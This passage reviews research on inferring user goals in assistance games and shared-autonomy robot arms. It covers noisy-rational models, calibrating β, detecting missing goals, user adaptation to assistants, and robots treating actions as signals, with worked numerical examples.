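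*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses a much smaller building game to show a limit of the noisy-rational model that tuning β can't remove. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one. An L shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order, while the alternative shape needs both at the side. A highly rational person who wants the L and ignores the robot is equally likely to start with the top or the side, while one who wants the alternative always starts at the side. Seeing the person place a block at the side can therefore at most double the odds that they want the alternative.

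If the robot starts with a 25 per cent belief in the alternative, a side block raises that to 40 per cent. The robot still considers the L more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Starting with the top block also leads to an L. When the robot's initial belief in the alternative is below one third, the person cannot get the alternative built. The paper proposes a robot that expects people to choose actions partly to inform it. In the Minecraft game, a wrong guess does less harm because people can break a wrong block and the assistant can learn from that.

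Acting too early on a guess is a problem in larger games too. In *MindZero* (2026), a helper tries to infer which two coloured blocks a simulated builder wants to put together. The helper saves little time if it waits too long, but committing to the wrong pair can lose the builder a lot of time.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that if both players in a repeated game follow certain learning rules, their average reward approaches at least 63 per cent of what the best pair of strategies would earn. The shortfall from that level shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The guarantee doesn't assume a noisy-rational user, but it requires the human to follow the prescribed learning rule, which is also a strong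 assumption.

Laidlaw and colleagues hoped that assistance games would eventually be used to train language models, with chat messages as the actions and a second language model simulating the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to chat assistants that must decide when to ask a clarifying question. The users are simulated, but the assistant's internal model of the user is deliberately made different from the simulator used to test it, which makes the test less circular.

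*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant that does not infer the programmer's goal. The assistant instead learns to increase what the programmer can achieve next, whatever they are trying to write, and to stop generating code at points where the programmer should decide. In a user study, programmers preferred it to a baseline assistant.

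## Fitting the noise level to the user

The noisy-rational model did badly in Laidlaw and Dragan's Overcooked tests and in Minecraft, but researchers had not fitted its rationality level, β, to people in either case, and the simulated partners were more capable than real ones. Some robot arms failed because their list of goals didn't include what the user wanted. A defender of the model can therefore argue that the formula is sound and that designers have used it with the wrong β or an incomplete list of goals. Researchers have tried to fix both problems.

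### Measuring β

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimate β by calibration. They tell a person what to aim for, such as a number of points for each colour of tile, and collect feedback based on that known reward. They then choose the β that makes the feedback most probable:

β̂ = argmax [β · r(c) − log Σ exp(β · r(c′))]

Here c is the option the person chose, r is its reward, and the sum runs over all the options c′. In a comparison, the options are two paths. In an emergency stop, the person sees a robot's planned path and chooses when it should halt, so the options are the possible stopping times. In a demonstration, the person chooses among the available actions at each step. The value of each action then depends on β too, because a noisy person will also make mistakes later.

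Suppose someone compares 20 pairs of paths, and the better path is always worth 1 point more. If she picks the better path 18 times, the best estimate of β is the natural logarithm of 18/2, or about 2.2. If she picks it 15 times, the estimate is about 1.1, and if she picks it 10 times, it is 0. The same person may have a high β for comparisons and a low one for demonstrations, which are harder to give. Yet many designers use one value for all types of feedback.

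Ghosal and colleagues first tested the method with simulated people on a grid of 100 tiles in four colours. A program used five pieces of feedback to infer how much a person valued each colour. The researchers scored it by regret, where 0 means it could then plan as well as with the true reward and 1 means no better than moving at random. One version used a default β of 1, another used a fitted β, and a third used the true value. When people were noisier than the default implied, fitting β reduced regret substantially and did about as well as using the true value. Using the default did little harm when people were less noisy than it implied.

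### Why it is worse to overestimate

Under the noisy-rational model, a choice that is worse than the best one by Δ, measured by the person's true reward, has a probability of at most exp(−β · Δ). For a loss of 1 point, this limit is 37 per cent at β = 1 but 0.7 per cent at β = 5. An assistant that assumes too high a β will therefore treat a single slip as strong evidence against what the person really wants. It will also be more certain of whatever it infers.

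A low β is safer because it leaves the assistant closer to its initial uncertainty. Ghosal and colleagues go further and state that if the person always chooses perfectly, no reward explains the choices better than the true one, whatever β is assumed. This isn't correct as stated, because their proof leaves out the denominator of the formula. If someone correctly picks a path that is better by half a point, a reward that makes it better by a whole point gives that choice a higher probability. But the true reward always gives a correct choice between two paths a probability of at least one half, so a single correct comparison can at most double the odds of a rival reward against the true one.

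Regret on a grid doesn't measure delay, which matters to someone holding a joystick. The program planned once, after it had all the feedback, but a live assistant has to decide when to start helping. The earlier user, for example, slips at random 12 per cent of the time, so her β is 2. Suppose an assistant commits to the mug or the bowl once it gives either one a 95 per cent probability. If it assumes a β of 10, it commits after one push and is wrong 12 per cent of the time. With the correct β, it needs one object to lead by two pushes, which takes 2.5 pushes on average, and it is wrong 1.8 per cent of the time. If it assumes a β of 0.5, it needs a lead of six and is almost never wrong, but it waits for about eight pushes, by which time she may have nearly reached the object by herself.

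### Biases that look like noise

Real people's choices are biased as well as noisy, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who were short-sighted, who gave too much weight to intense moments, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Fitting β to demonstrations reduced regret for the first two biases but not for optimism. For a simulated person who was short-sighted and also gave too much weight to intense moments, regret averaged 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 when the program was given the exact biases.

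Short-sightedness probably resembles noise because someone who ignores distant rewards sees less difference between her options, so her choices look less consistent to an observer who counts those rewards. The best-fitting β also stayed nearly the same whatever the simulated person was trying to do, so a value from calibration carried over to new tasks, though it varied more for optimists. At the most extreme levels of optimism and pessimism, the noisy-rational model couldn't fit the behaviour well with any reward.

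A good fit did not guarantee success either. The noisy-rational model could imitate extremely short-sighted people almost perfectly, but about equally well with many different rewards, so their behaviour was weak evidence of which reward was the true one. Part of the benefit of fitting may also come simply from assuming people are less competent. For short-sighted people, lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 worked nearly as well as using the fitted value.

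### Seven people and a slippery grid

The same paper includes a study with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons, five of each for each of five rewards shown on screen. The demonstrations were deliberately hard. Participants steered with the arrow keys at six steps a second, and if they didn't press a key in time, they kept moving in the same direction. For the comparisons, they had as long as they liked and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

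To infer each of the five rewards, the researchers used a β fitted to the person's feedback on the other four. Compared with assuming that β was 1, this significantly improved what the program learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people had answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The paper gives the sizes of these gains only in a chart. The p-values may be too low, since the analysis seems to treat the 35 trials as independent although they came from seven people.

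Some of the errors in the demonstrations were probably not random, because a late key press always prolonged the previous movement. The study is some evidence that a fitted β can account for real people's errors, including ones that follow a pattern. But nobody received help from the program, so the study is evidence about learning a reward, not about assisting someone.

### When a comparison teaches more than a demonstration

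In the simulations, the program learned more from a demonstration than from the best comparison only when people were fairly rational. The advantage seems to come from the person choosing one path out of all possible paths. At low β, the program learned more from the best comparison, even when people were equally noisy in both.

For example, suppose a person likes either red or blue tiles, and there are ten paths, of which one is all red, one is all blue, and eight have equal amounts of each. The path in her favourite colour is worth 1, the path in the other colour −1, and the mixed ones 0. At β = 0.5, she will demonstrate a mixed path 78 per cent of the time, which reveals nothing about her preference. If she is instead asked to choose between the red path and the blue one, she will pick her favourite colour 73 per cent of the time, so every answer gives some evidence of her preference.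 At β = 5, she will demonstrate the path in her favourite colour 95 per cent of the time, and the advantage of the comparison almost disappears.

Demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when there are many things the user might like. Comparing red with blue doesn't help if the user cares only about green, while a careful demonstration would reveal that preference immediately. A program that chooses its own questions therefore needs a good estimate of β before it asks anything. If it overestimates how well people demonstrate, it will keep asking for demonstrations.

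### When the goal is not on the list

A low β can also mean that the robot doesn't know the person's goal. Her inputs may look like noise under every goal it knows because she is steering competently towards something else. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) therefore had a robot estimate β together with the person's aim. They treated β as situational confidence, a measure of how well any goal the robot knows can explain what the person is doing.

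In one experiment, 12 people pushed on a real robot arm to correct the way it carried a cup. The robot's model included the feature that needed correcting, such as the cup's height above the table, in only half the tasks. In the others, a robot with a fixed β changed other parts of its behaviour to account for the push. Estimating β made the learned behaviour significantly closer to the target in those tasks (p = 0.001) and made no difference in the rest. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes when β was estimated (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot significantly higher for understanding them or for completing the task.

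Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, applied the idea to steering an arm. Their system, CASA, calculates a separate β for each goal it knows:

β̂ = t · k / (2 · (λ + waste))

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in each action, and λ is a constant that keeps the estimate from growing without limit. Waste is the extra cost of the user's actions so far, compared with the best route to that goal. CASA picks the most likely goal and blends the robot's movement with the user's. The user gets a 1/β̂ share of control, or full control if β̂ is below 1.

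Suppose t · k is 60 and λ is negligible. If the user has wasted 6 units of cost on the way to the mug, β̂ is 5 and the robot takes 80 per cent of the control. If the user has wasted 60 units, β̂ is 0.5 and the robot does nothing. When β̂ is low for every goal on its list, the robot asks for demonstrations of the missing goal, learns a cost function from them, and adds it to the list.

Ordinary goal inference can't give this warning, because Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of the known goals add up to one. If a user's movements are a million times less likely than normal for someone reaching for the mug, and a billion times less likely for someone reaching for the bowl, the robot will assign a 99.9 per cent probability to the mug. In a test with a near-perfect route to a goal the robot didn't know, ordinary inference quickly gave one of the known goals a probability of almost 1, while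 CASA's confidence in both known goals stayed low enough to leave the user in full control.

### Testing CASA

In a case study with expert users, Zurek and colleagues compared CASA with a predict-then-blend assistant that fixed β at 1 and helped more as the hand approached its predicted goal. Both assistants helped when the user was heading for a known goal. In the other two tasks, the user had to reach an unknown goal or pour out a cup at an unknown place, and both routes passed close to a known goal. The blending assistant pulled the arm towards that known goal, while CASA did not interfere. After learning from demonstrations, CASA recognised the new tasks and began to help with them.

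Eleven people then steered the same simulated arm with a keyboard, because the pandemic had ruled out a physical robot. Each tried the tasks with no assistance, with blending and with CASA, in balanced order. With the known goal, people using CASA pressed fewer keys (p < 0.0001) and stayed closer to the intended path (p = 0.0013) than with no assistance, and CASA did about as well as blending. On the two unknown tasks, people pressed fewer keys (p = 0.0005) and made smaller errors (p = 0.005) with CASA than with blending. At this stage CASA was almost the same as no assistance, so its advantage over blending came from not interfering.

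Participants then gave five demonstrations of each unknown task and tried it again. CASA now reduced their effort compared with no assistance (p < 0.0001). Their paths to the unknown goal were no more accurate or efficient than before, but pouring, the harder task, improved on more measures. People also felt the robot understood them, which they had not felt with any method before it learned the tasks. Practice may explain part of these gains, since the retest came last and the unassisted attempts seem to come from the earlier round.

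The study supports withdrawing help when no known goal fits. It doesn't show how much of the advantage came from estimating β, because the blending assistant also used a different rule for when to help. A very noisy user who wants a known goal can also look like someone with a new one, as Zurek and colleagues acknowledge, and CASA would then withdraw help from the person who needs it most.

A missing goal causes just as much trouble on a physical arm. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people to grasp an object behind and between two others. The assistant's list of possible goals included only the other two. People did significantly worse with this assistant than with no help, and nobody preferred it. Their frustration averaged 5.28 out of 7, against 1.61 when they steered alone. One said the robot was "stuck in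 an infinite loop". A version that found the objects with a camera lowered frustration to 2.11, and most participants liked it best, though 38 per cent still preferred to steer alone.

This assistant scored each object by how close it was and whether the user was pushing towards it, rather than using the Boltzmann formula. An incomplete list of objects can therefore cause other user models to fail too, and finding the missing object can solve the problem without changing β.

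### Errors that point the wrong way

Neither repair works when a person's errors consistently point towards another goal on the list. Suppose someone confuses left and right when the robot's hand is upside down but otherwise steers correctly. In calibration, 90 of her 100 pushes are correct, so the fitted β is the logarithm of 9, or 2.2. Later, with the hand upside down, she wants the bowl on the right but pushes three times towards the mug on the left. The assistant then assigns the mug a probability of 99.9 per cent. As with the mirrored joystick, a lower β would only reduce the probability of the wrong object, to 82 per cent at β = 0.5 and 57 per cent at β = 0.1.

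If a user confused left and right all the time, calibration would give a β of 0 and the assistant would ignore her. A negative β would reverse her left and right pushes, but it would also reverse her up and down pushes, which are correct.

Situational confidence does no better here. Three steady pushes to the left form an excellent route to the mug, so CASA would find almost no waste and hand most of the control to the robot. Bobu and colleagues saw something similar with real people. They asked participants to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, an aim the robot's model didn't include. The model did include keeping away from a laptop, and some of the participants' routes also kept well clear of it, so the robot inferred with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop.

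A variable β can correct a consistent error if something else identifies which choices are wrong. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* applies this idea to language models that learn from preferences between answers. A second language model rates how likely each preference is to reflect a cognitive bias, and the method lowers β for those likely to be biased. In the main tests, three of every four simulated preferences favoured the biased answer. If those three count for 0.1 each and the sound one for 0.9, the sound one outweighs them, whereas with a single β the biased majority would have outweighed it. Models trained with the variable β did choose unbiased answers more often. The correction depended on the second model's ability to recognise bias, and for one dataset the method also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to show where that model's scores were reversed.

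Fitting β would help with some of the failures measured in the earlier experiments but not others. It would have kept the Minecraft model from predicting people worse than random guessing. It would probably also help the Overcooked assistant that expected too capable a partner, as suggested by the success of Albatross, which estimates β during play. Fitting β would not make the model predict long pauses or a player's favourite route. In the cup-stacking study, the researchers had already fitted β, and the model still did no better than a coin toss. With Lunar Lander players who fire the engine late, a lower β would make the assistant less sure of what they want but would not lead it to fire sooner.

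An earlier Bayesian arm mistook a drawer for a notepad. Situational confidence should help with that error, provided that the user's movements fit the notepad poorly. The Bayesian system compared with CASPER mistook a box of sweetener for the place to pour pasta. Situational confidence would help less there, because the box was on the system's list of possible goals and the gripper's movement fitted it.

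### Confidence in recent assistants

No live study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a fixed β with one estimated from the user's inputs during assistance. The tabletop system of Fu and colleagues keeps β fixed but uses a simple test to detect a missing goal. If the user's input points away from the movement the robot would make for every goal on its list, the robot stops helping, and a language model uses the mismatch when proposing new goals. The robot also learns from the user's steering. On tasks for which it had no prepared skills, people succeeded every time by their third attempt, though by then they had also practised twice. The study did not include a version without the missing-goal test, so the test's contribution is unknown.

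CASPER, by Liu and colleagues, measures confidence without a model of noise. It runs the same vision-language model several times in parallel, and the robot offers help only if enough of the answers agree. In tests on recorded steering, removing this check led to more false predictions. But agreement shares a weakness with β, since several copies of a model can all make the same mistake.

*Legible Shared Autonomy*, a system from 2026, still uses the Boltzmann formula with a constant β and takes into account both progress towards the goal and the effort of pushing the joystick. The paper mentions learning these settings from demonstrations as an alternative.

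Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, update their estimate of the user's rationality during the task, but they define rationality as how many steps ahead the person reasons about the robot. At the lowest level, the person ignores the robot. At each higher level, the person responds to a robot that expects the level below. The method compares the machine's motion with what each level predicts and gradually gives older evidence less weight, so the estimate can change when the person's behavior does. They tested it only on simulated users, and it can describe a person only as a mixture of levels computed beforehand.

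## Users who adapt to the assistant

In the scheme of Ascencio Trejo and colleagues, a person at the lowest level of reasoning ignores the robot. Most of the assistants described so far assume that every user does this, and interpret each push on the joystick as if the user were steering the arm without assistance. Aronson and Short (2024) call this the stationarity assumption in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*. It simplifies the robot's task, because without it the robot has to interpret inputs that depend on what the user expects the robot to do. But people learn to control a machine by watching how it responds, and an assistant changes that response.

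### Popping bubbles with more or less help

Aronson and Short had 24 people, most of them students, play a computer game in which they steered a spiked ball into drifting bubbles with the arrow keys. The ball could cross the window in about 0.6 seconds, so precise steering was hard. Each person played three one-minute rounds in balanced order. In one round they had no help. In another, the ball's movement blended their input equally with the assistant's. In the third, the assistant did all the steering. It used the key presses only to infer which bubble the player wanted, based on a Boltzmann model of the player.

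The more help people had, the more bubbles they popped (F(2,69) = 218.6). They also said they played differently with help. With the equal blend, ten people talked about steering in a general direction, compared with three without help. One "stopped caring about accuracy" because the system took care of it. When the assistant steered by itself, ten people said they pressed keys at random and eight said they hardly pressed any. Only one person described doing either without help.

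The recorded key presses fit these accounts. People changed direction most without help, less with the blend, and least when the assistant steered by itself. This alone wouldn't prove that they had changed strategy, because a ball that overshoots less needs fewer corrections from a player with the same habits. The accounts aren't conclusive either, because Aronson and Short asked people directly whether they had changed their strategy, which may have prompted some to say yes. The key presses and accounts are more convincing together, especially for the round in which the assistant steered. In that round, people held down a single key for long stretches, which makes little sense as an attempt to steer.

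Under a noisy-rational model, the assistant wrongly counts both new strategies as evidence of a particular goal. It treats steering towards the middle of a cluster as a slightly inaccurate attempt at one bubble, and it infers a target from a key held down at random, which gives no information about any bubble. This did no visible harm in the game, where every bubble was worth the same, but it would matter if the player wanted one bubble in particular.

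### Reaching a cup while the assistant pulls away

Aronson and Short then set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to pick up one of two cups of sweets. Participants steered the hand horizontally with a joystick and pressed a button to lower it. The assistant's list of goals contained three points in a triangle around the cups but neither cup, so its assistance pulled the hand away from what people wanted.

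The study analysed 30 people, who each made eight attempts. In the first four, the user and the assistant had equal weight, and people grasped a cup 42 times out of 120 (35 per cent). The next four depended on how well they had done:

| Second set of attempts | People | User's weight | Arm speed | Successes | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 16 | 0.8 | half | 61 of 64 | 10.6 s |
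| Unchanged | 9 | 0.5 | same | 16 of 36 | 14.9 s |
| Harder | 5 | 0.2 | 1.5 times | 10 of 20 | 26.4 s |

Everyone succeeded at least once. People improved with practice, averaging 0.3 more successes in the later halves of the two sets than in the earlier halves (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.56).

Aronson and Short argue that people could not have succeeded without adapting to the assistance. That seems overstated for the equal blend, where a full push was about as strong as the assistant's pull. Someone who just kept pushing towards the cup from wherever the hand was would usually have made progress without knowing what the assistant was doing.

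People's behavior near the cup is better evidence. With the assistant on, the hand stayed still only where the forces on it balanced, and several participants described finding such a place above a cup before starting the descent. In the harder setting, no push could cancel a full pull from the assistant, so the people who succeeded probably did so by influencing which point it pulled towards. One participant began by moving the joystick around just to see how the arm responded. A noisy-rational model would treat those test pushes as attempts to reach something.

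### How compensation hides a bad user model

Suppose the hand's movement is an equal blend of the user's input and the assistant's. The user wants the hand to stay above a cup, but the assistant pulls left at 60 per cent of full strength, so she has to push right equally hard to keep it there. Without an assistant, she could let go of the joystick. If she grasps the cup in both cases, a table of success rates won't show the difference.

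Her pushes can also make the problem worse, because the assistant treats each push to the right as evidence that she wants something on the right. If she keeps pushing, it will eventually start pulling right, and she will have to push left. She may still get the cup, but only by correcting the assistant in both directions.

The cup study can't show how much extra effort this took, because nobody used the arm without the assistant. The easier setting gives a rough idea of how much the interference mattered. The 16 people who had succeeded at most once in four attempts succeeded in 95 per cent of their attempts once the assistant had less influence. But by then they had also had some practice, and the arm moved at half speed, so the change in influence can't account for all the improvement.

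A test of an assistant therefore needs to measure effort as well as success, for example by how long people use the joystick and how hard they push. Even these measures can miss a reduced sense of agency, the feeling that you are making things happen. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people controlled how much the robot helped them, and higher levels of help reduced their sense of agency. In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024), Aronson and Short propose analysing assistants without relying on assumptions about users' behaviour. They treat the assistant as part of the machine that the user operates, and use control theory to study how the whole system responds.

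### Giving in to the robot

Users can also change what they are trying to do. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) asked 51 people to clear two bottles from a table with a robot arm. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then programmed the robot to prefer the other one.

One version of the robot estimated how willing the person was to give in. In its user model, a person who sees the robot heading for a different goal switches to that goal with probability α and otherwise sticks to their own. Someone with an α of 0.75 has a 6 per cent chance of refusing to switch twice in a row, while someone with an α of 0.25 has a 56 per cent chance, so two refusals multiply the odds that the person is the stubborn type rather than the flexible type by nine. The robot kept to its own goal with people who seemed flexible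 and followed those who seemed stubborn.

Of the 16 people whose robot estimated their flexibility, 9 had switched to the robot's preferred bottle by the last of three trials. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot followed their preference changed bottles at any point. Trust in these two robots did not differ significantly, but people trusted a third robot, which always went to its own preferred bottle, less than the one that estimated their flexibility (p = 0.010).

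This creates a problem for goal inference that may not show up in success rates or effort. If a robot guesses the wrong goal and the user gives in, her next inputs will match the guess, and the recordings will make the robot look as if it had been right from the start. People would probably give in less often over something they cared about, since these participants cared little which bottle went first. The researchers had also told the people using the two adaptive robots that the robot might not follow their inputs.

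### Showing people what the robot has guessed

Without other information, a user has to work out a robot arm's goal from its movement. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of displaying the probability that the robot assigns to each goal on a screen. In an online study, 25 people watched the start of an arm's movement and decided whether to give a command or let it continue. In a laboratory study, ten people steered a real arm that used hindsight optimisation. In both studies, people gave significantly less input when they could see the probabilities (p < 0.005), although the robot's inference was the same.

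Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people intervene more when they can see that the robot is wrong and let go when they can see that it is right. The reported measurements support the second claim better than the first, because they show only that total input fell and don't separate the moments when the robot was right from those when it was wrong.

The researchers then changed the robot's user model to fit this conclusion. The original model assigned an input a, given in position s by a user who wants goal θ, the cost

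C(a, θ) = distance(s + a, θ) − distance(s, θ) + ‖a‖

where ‖a‖ is the size of the input and stands for effort. The probability of the input is proportional to exp(−β · C), so this is a Boltzmann model with costs in place of values. The new version multiplies the effort by b(θ), the probability that the robot is currently displaying for that goal:

C(a, θ) = distance(s + a, θ) − distance(s, θ) + b(θ) · ‖a‖

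The new model assumes that a user has little reason to make an effort if the screen already shows the right goal. Suppose it shows 80 per cent for the mug and 20 per cent for the bowl, and the user gives a push of size 1 that brings the hand equally close to both. In the original model, this push doesn't change the probabilities. In the new one, with β = 2, it lowers the mug's probability to 55 per cent, because someone who wanted the mug would probably have let the robot continue without help. If the user gives no input, the penalty for effort is zero for every goal and the probabilities stay the same, but a separate rule gradually gives the robot more control.

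Twelve people used the new method for three kitchen tasks, such as fetching a salt or pepper shaker and returning it. They also did the tasks with the original method, with and without the screen. They gave significantly less input with the new method in every task, and rated it higher for control and for how well it predicted their goals. The new user model may not account for all of the gain, because the new method also included the rule that hands over control when the user lets go.

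*What Is My Robot Thinking?* varied only the feedback, so it gives cleaner evidence that people respond to a displayed guess. Its participants put groceries on shelves and sorted recycling. They received either no feedback or one of four kinds: the robot's best guess or several possible goals with their probabilities, shown on a screen or spoken aloud. All four kinds significantly increased the share of the time that the robot's guess matched the user's goal. They also reduced how often the guess changed. Since the software was the same in every condition, people must have steered in ways it could interpret more easily. A user model's accuracy therefore depends partly on whether users are told what it has inferred.

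In each task, 88 per cent of participants preferred some form of feedback to none. In the shelving task, 52 per cent liked the screen with all the probabilities best, and 24 per cent the screen with only the best guess. In the more cluttered recycling task, 16 per cent liked the screen with all the probabilities best, and 48 per cent the one with only the best guess. Showing the best guess on the screen raised trust in the recycling task from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7, but no kind of feedback significantly raised trust in the shelving task. The study used changes in the robot's guess as a sign of user corrections, so it did not measure effort directly.

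A robot arm can also convey its guess about the user's goal through how it responds to commands. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, the arm moved more sluggishly when its 12 users steered away from the object it had guessed. Compared with no assistance, ordinary assistance did not noticeably reduce the disagreement between users' commands and the robot's, and it increased disagreement when users went back and forth between objects. Adding the resistance reduced disagreement significantly, and ten of the 12 users preferred this version. But when the robot was confident, the same mechanism also pulled the arm towards its guess, so the result reflects both the information and the extra help.

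### Revealing the guess through movement

*Legible Shared Autonomy* has the robot choose movements that reveal its guess about which object the user wants. If a tissue and a cup are in nearly the same direction, the shortest paths to them look similar, so the robot veers away from the object it has inferred the user doesn't want.

To find such a movement, the system applies its Boltzmann user model to the robot. It asks how likely a user would be to make the robot's movement a if they wanted the guessed goal θ*, and compares this with the most likely alternative:

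L(a) = log P(a | s, θ*) − log max P(a | s, θ), over the other goals θ

A movement equally likely for either object scores 0, and one twice as likely for the tissue scores 0.69. The robot adds λ · L to its usual score for getting close to the goal, so a larger λ makes the path more revealing but less direct.

In a computer test with 20 people, the program paused halfway to two objects that were close together. With ordinary assistance, people said that the robot had understood their intention in 38 per cent of trials, and they correctly identified its guess in 54 per cent, barely better than chance. With λ = 5, both figures were 96 per cent. Raising λ to 10 increased both to 99 per cent, but ratings of how well the person and robot worked together did not improve, and some participants found the robot too assertive.

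Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. The revealing movements reduced the average size of their joystick input by 27 per cent (p = 0.004), but the task took 12 per cent longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). If the measure was an average over time, as in the computer test, total input fell by only about 18 per cent. Ratings of how intuitive the robot was rose from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10.

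The study shows that a robot that assumes its users are noisy-rational can work better with them if it helps them understand what it is doing. The study did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. The user would probably notice the mistake sooner, but it could also be harder to correct because the robot takes more control when it is confident.

### Choosing actions as signals

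People who know that a robot is learning from them may choose actions partly to inform it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac work out how much worse a robot does by ignoring this possibility. Their example is the small building game described earlier, where the person wants two more blocks added, either one on top and one at the side (an L) or both at the side.

A rational person who ignores the robot will start at the side half the time even if they want the L, so a side block can at most double the odds on the alternative. If the robot's initial belief in the alternative is b, its new belief is at most

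b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because assuming the person is even more rational cannot raise it. With b = 0.25 the ceiling is 0.4, so the robot in the earlier example builds the L whatever the person does.

The proposed solution is a robot that models people as thinking about how it will respond. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. If a person who wants the L assumes that the robot takes actions at face value and responds with some noise (β = 1), starting at the top is worth 1.76 points and starting at the side 1.20, because the top block leaves no doubt that the person wants the L. For someone who wants the alternative, the side is worth 0.80 and the top −0.24. A robot that models this reasoning can take a side block as a signal for the alternative.

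The strength of that signal depends on how carefully people choose. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain after one block. If the person's own β is 2, the robot's belief in the alternative rises from 0.25 to 0.55, just enough for it to build the right shape. If β is 1, that belief reaches only 0.40, the same as the ceiling. The reasoning also depends on the imagined robot being noisy. A robot without noise would complete the L after either block, so the person would have no reason to prefer one.

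Proofs and calculations support this ceiling and the benefit of overcoming it, but no experiment with people has shown either. The method would also fail with users who do not signal. Suppose a quarter of users want the alternative, the rest want the L, and nobody signals. Half of those who want the L will start at the side, and the robot will wrongly infer that they want the alternative. It will build the wrong shape for 37.5 per cent of all users, while a robot that does not treat actions as signals will fail only the 25 per cent who want the alternative. The robot that expects signals does better only if more than a third of the people who want the L signal.

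Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove a general version of this objection. They show that a robot that expects signals from someone who isn't signalling never does better than a robot that takes a signaller's actions at face value. The proof assumes that a face-value robot does at least as well with a signaller as with someone who isn't signalling. A face-value robot is also, by definition, the best partner for someone who isn't signalling, so replacing it with one that expects signals can't help that person.

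They then tested the idea on recordings of 60 people moving through a grid of tiles in three colours. Each colour could be safe or carry a points penalty. Half of the people had only tried to earn points, while the other half knew that someone else would learn from watching them. A program inferred from their routes which colours were safe. It did slightly worse when it assumed people were trying to teach than when it assumed they were only trying to earn points, even with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant.

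One reason is that only 70 per cent of the people asked to teach fitted the signalling model better than the ordinary noisy-rational one. In simulations, this mixture lowered the program's accuracy to 90 per cent. That accuracy would still have been higher than from taking actions at face value, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in other ways. The signalling model had still predicted their actions better than the ordinary one, which shows that a user model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what they want.

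Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that expects signals gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is wrong. In the building game, someone who gets the wrong shape from such a robot can start with the other block next time. With the face-value robot and a prior of 0.25, someone who wants the alternative has no first move that works. The reply depends on people learning how the robot interprets them. The cup study gives some reason to expect this, since people improved with practice even though the assistant pulled them away from the cups. Players in Overcooked likewise learned to keep clear of a partner that always took the same route.
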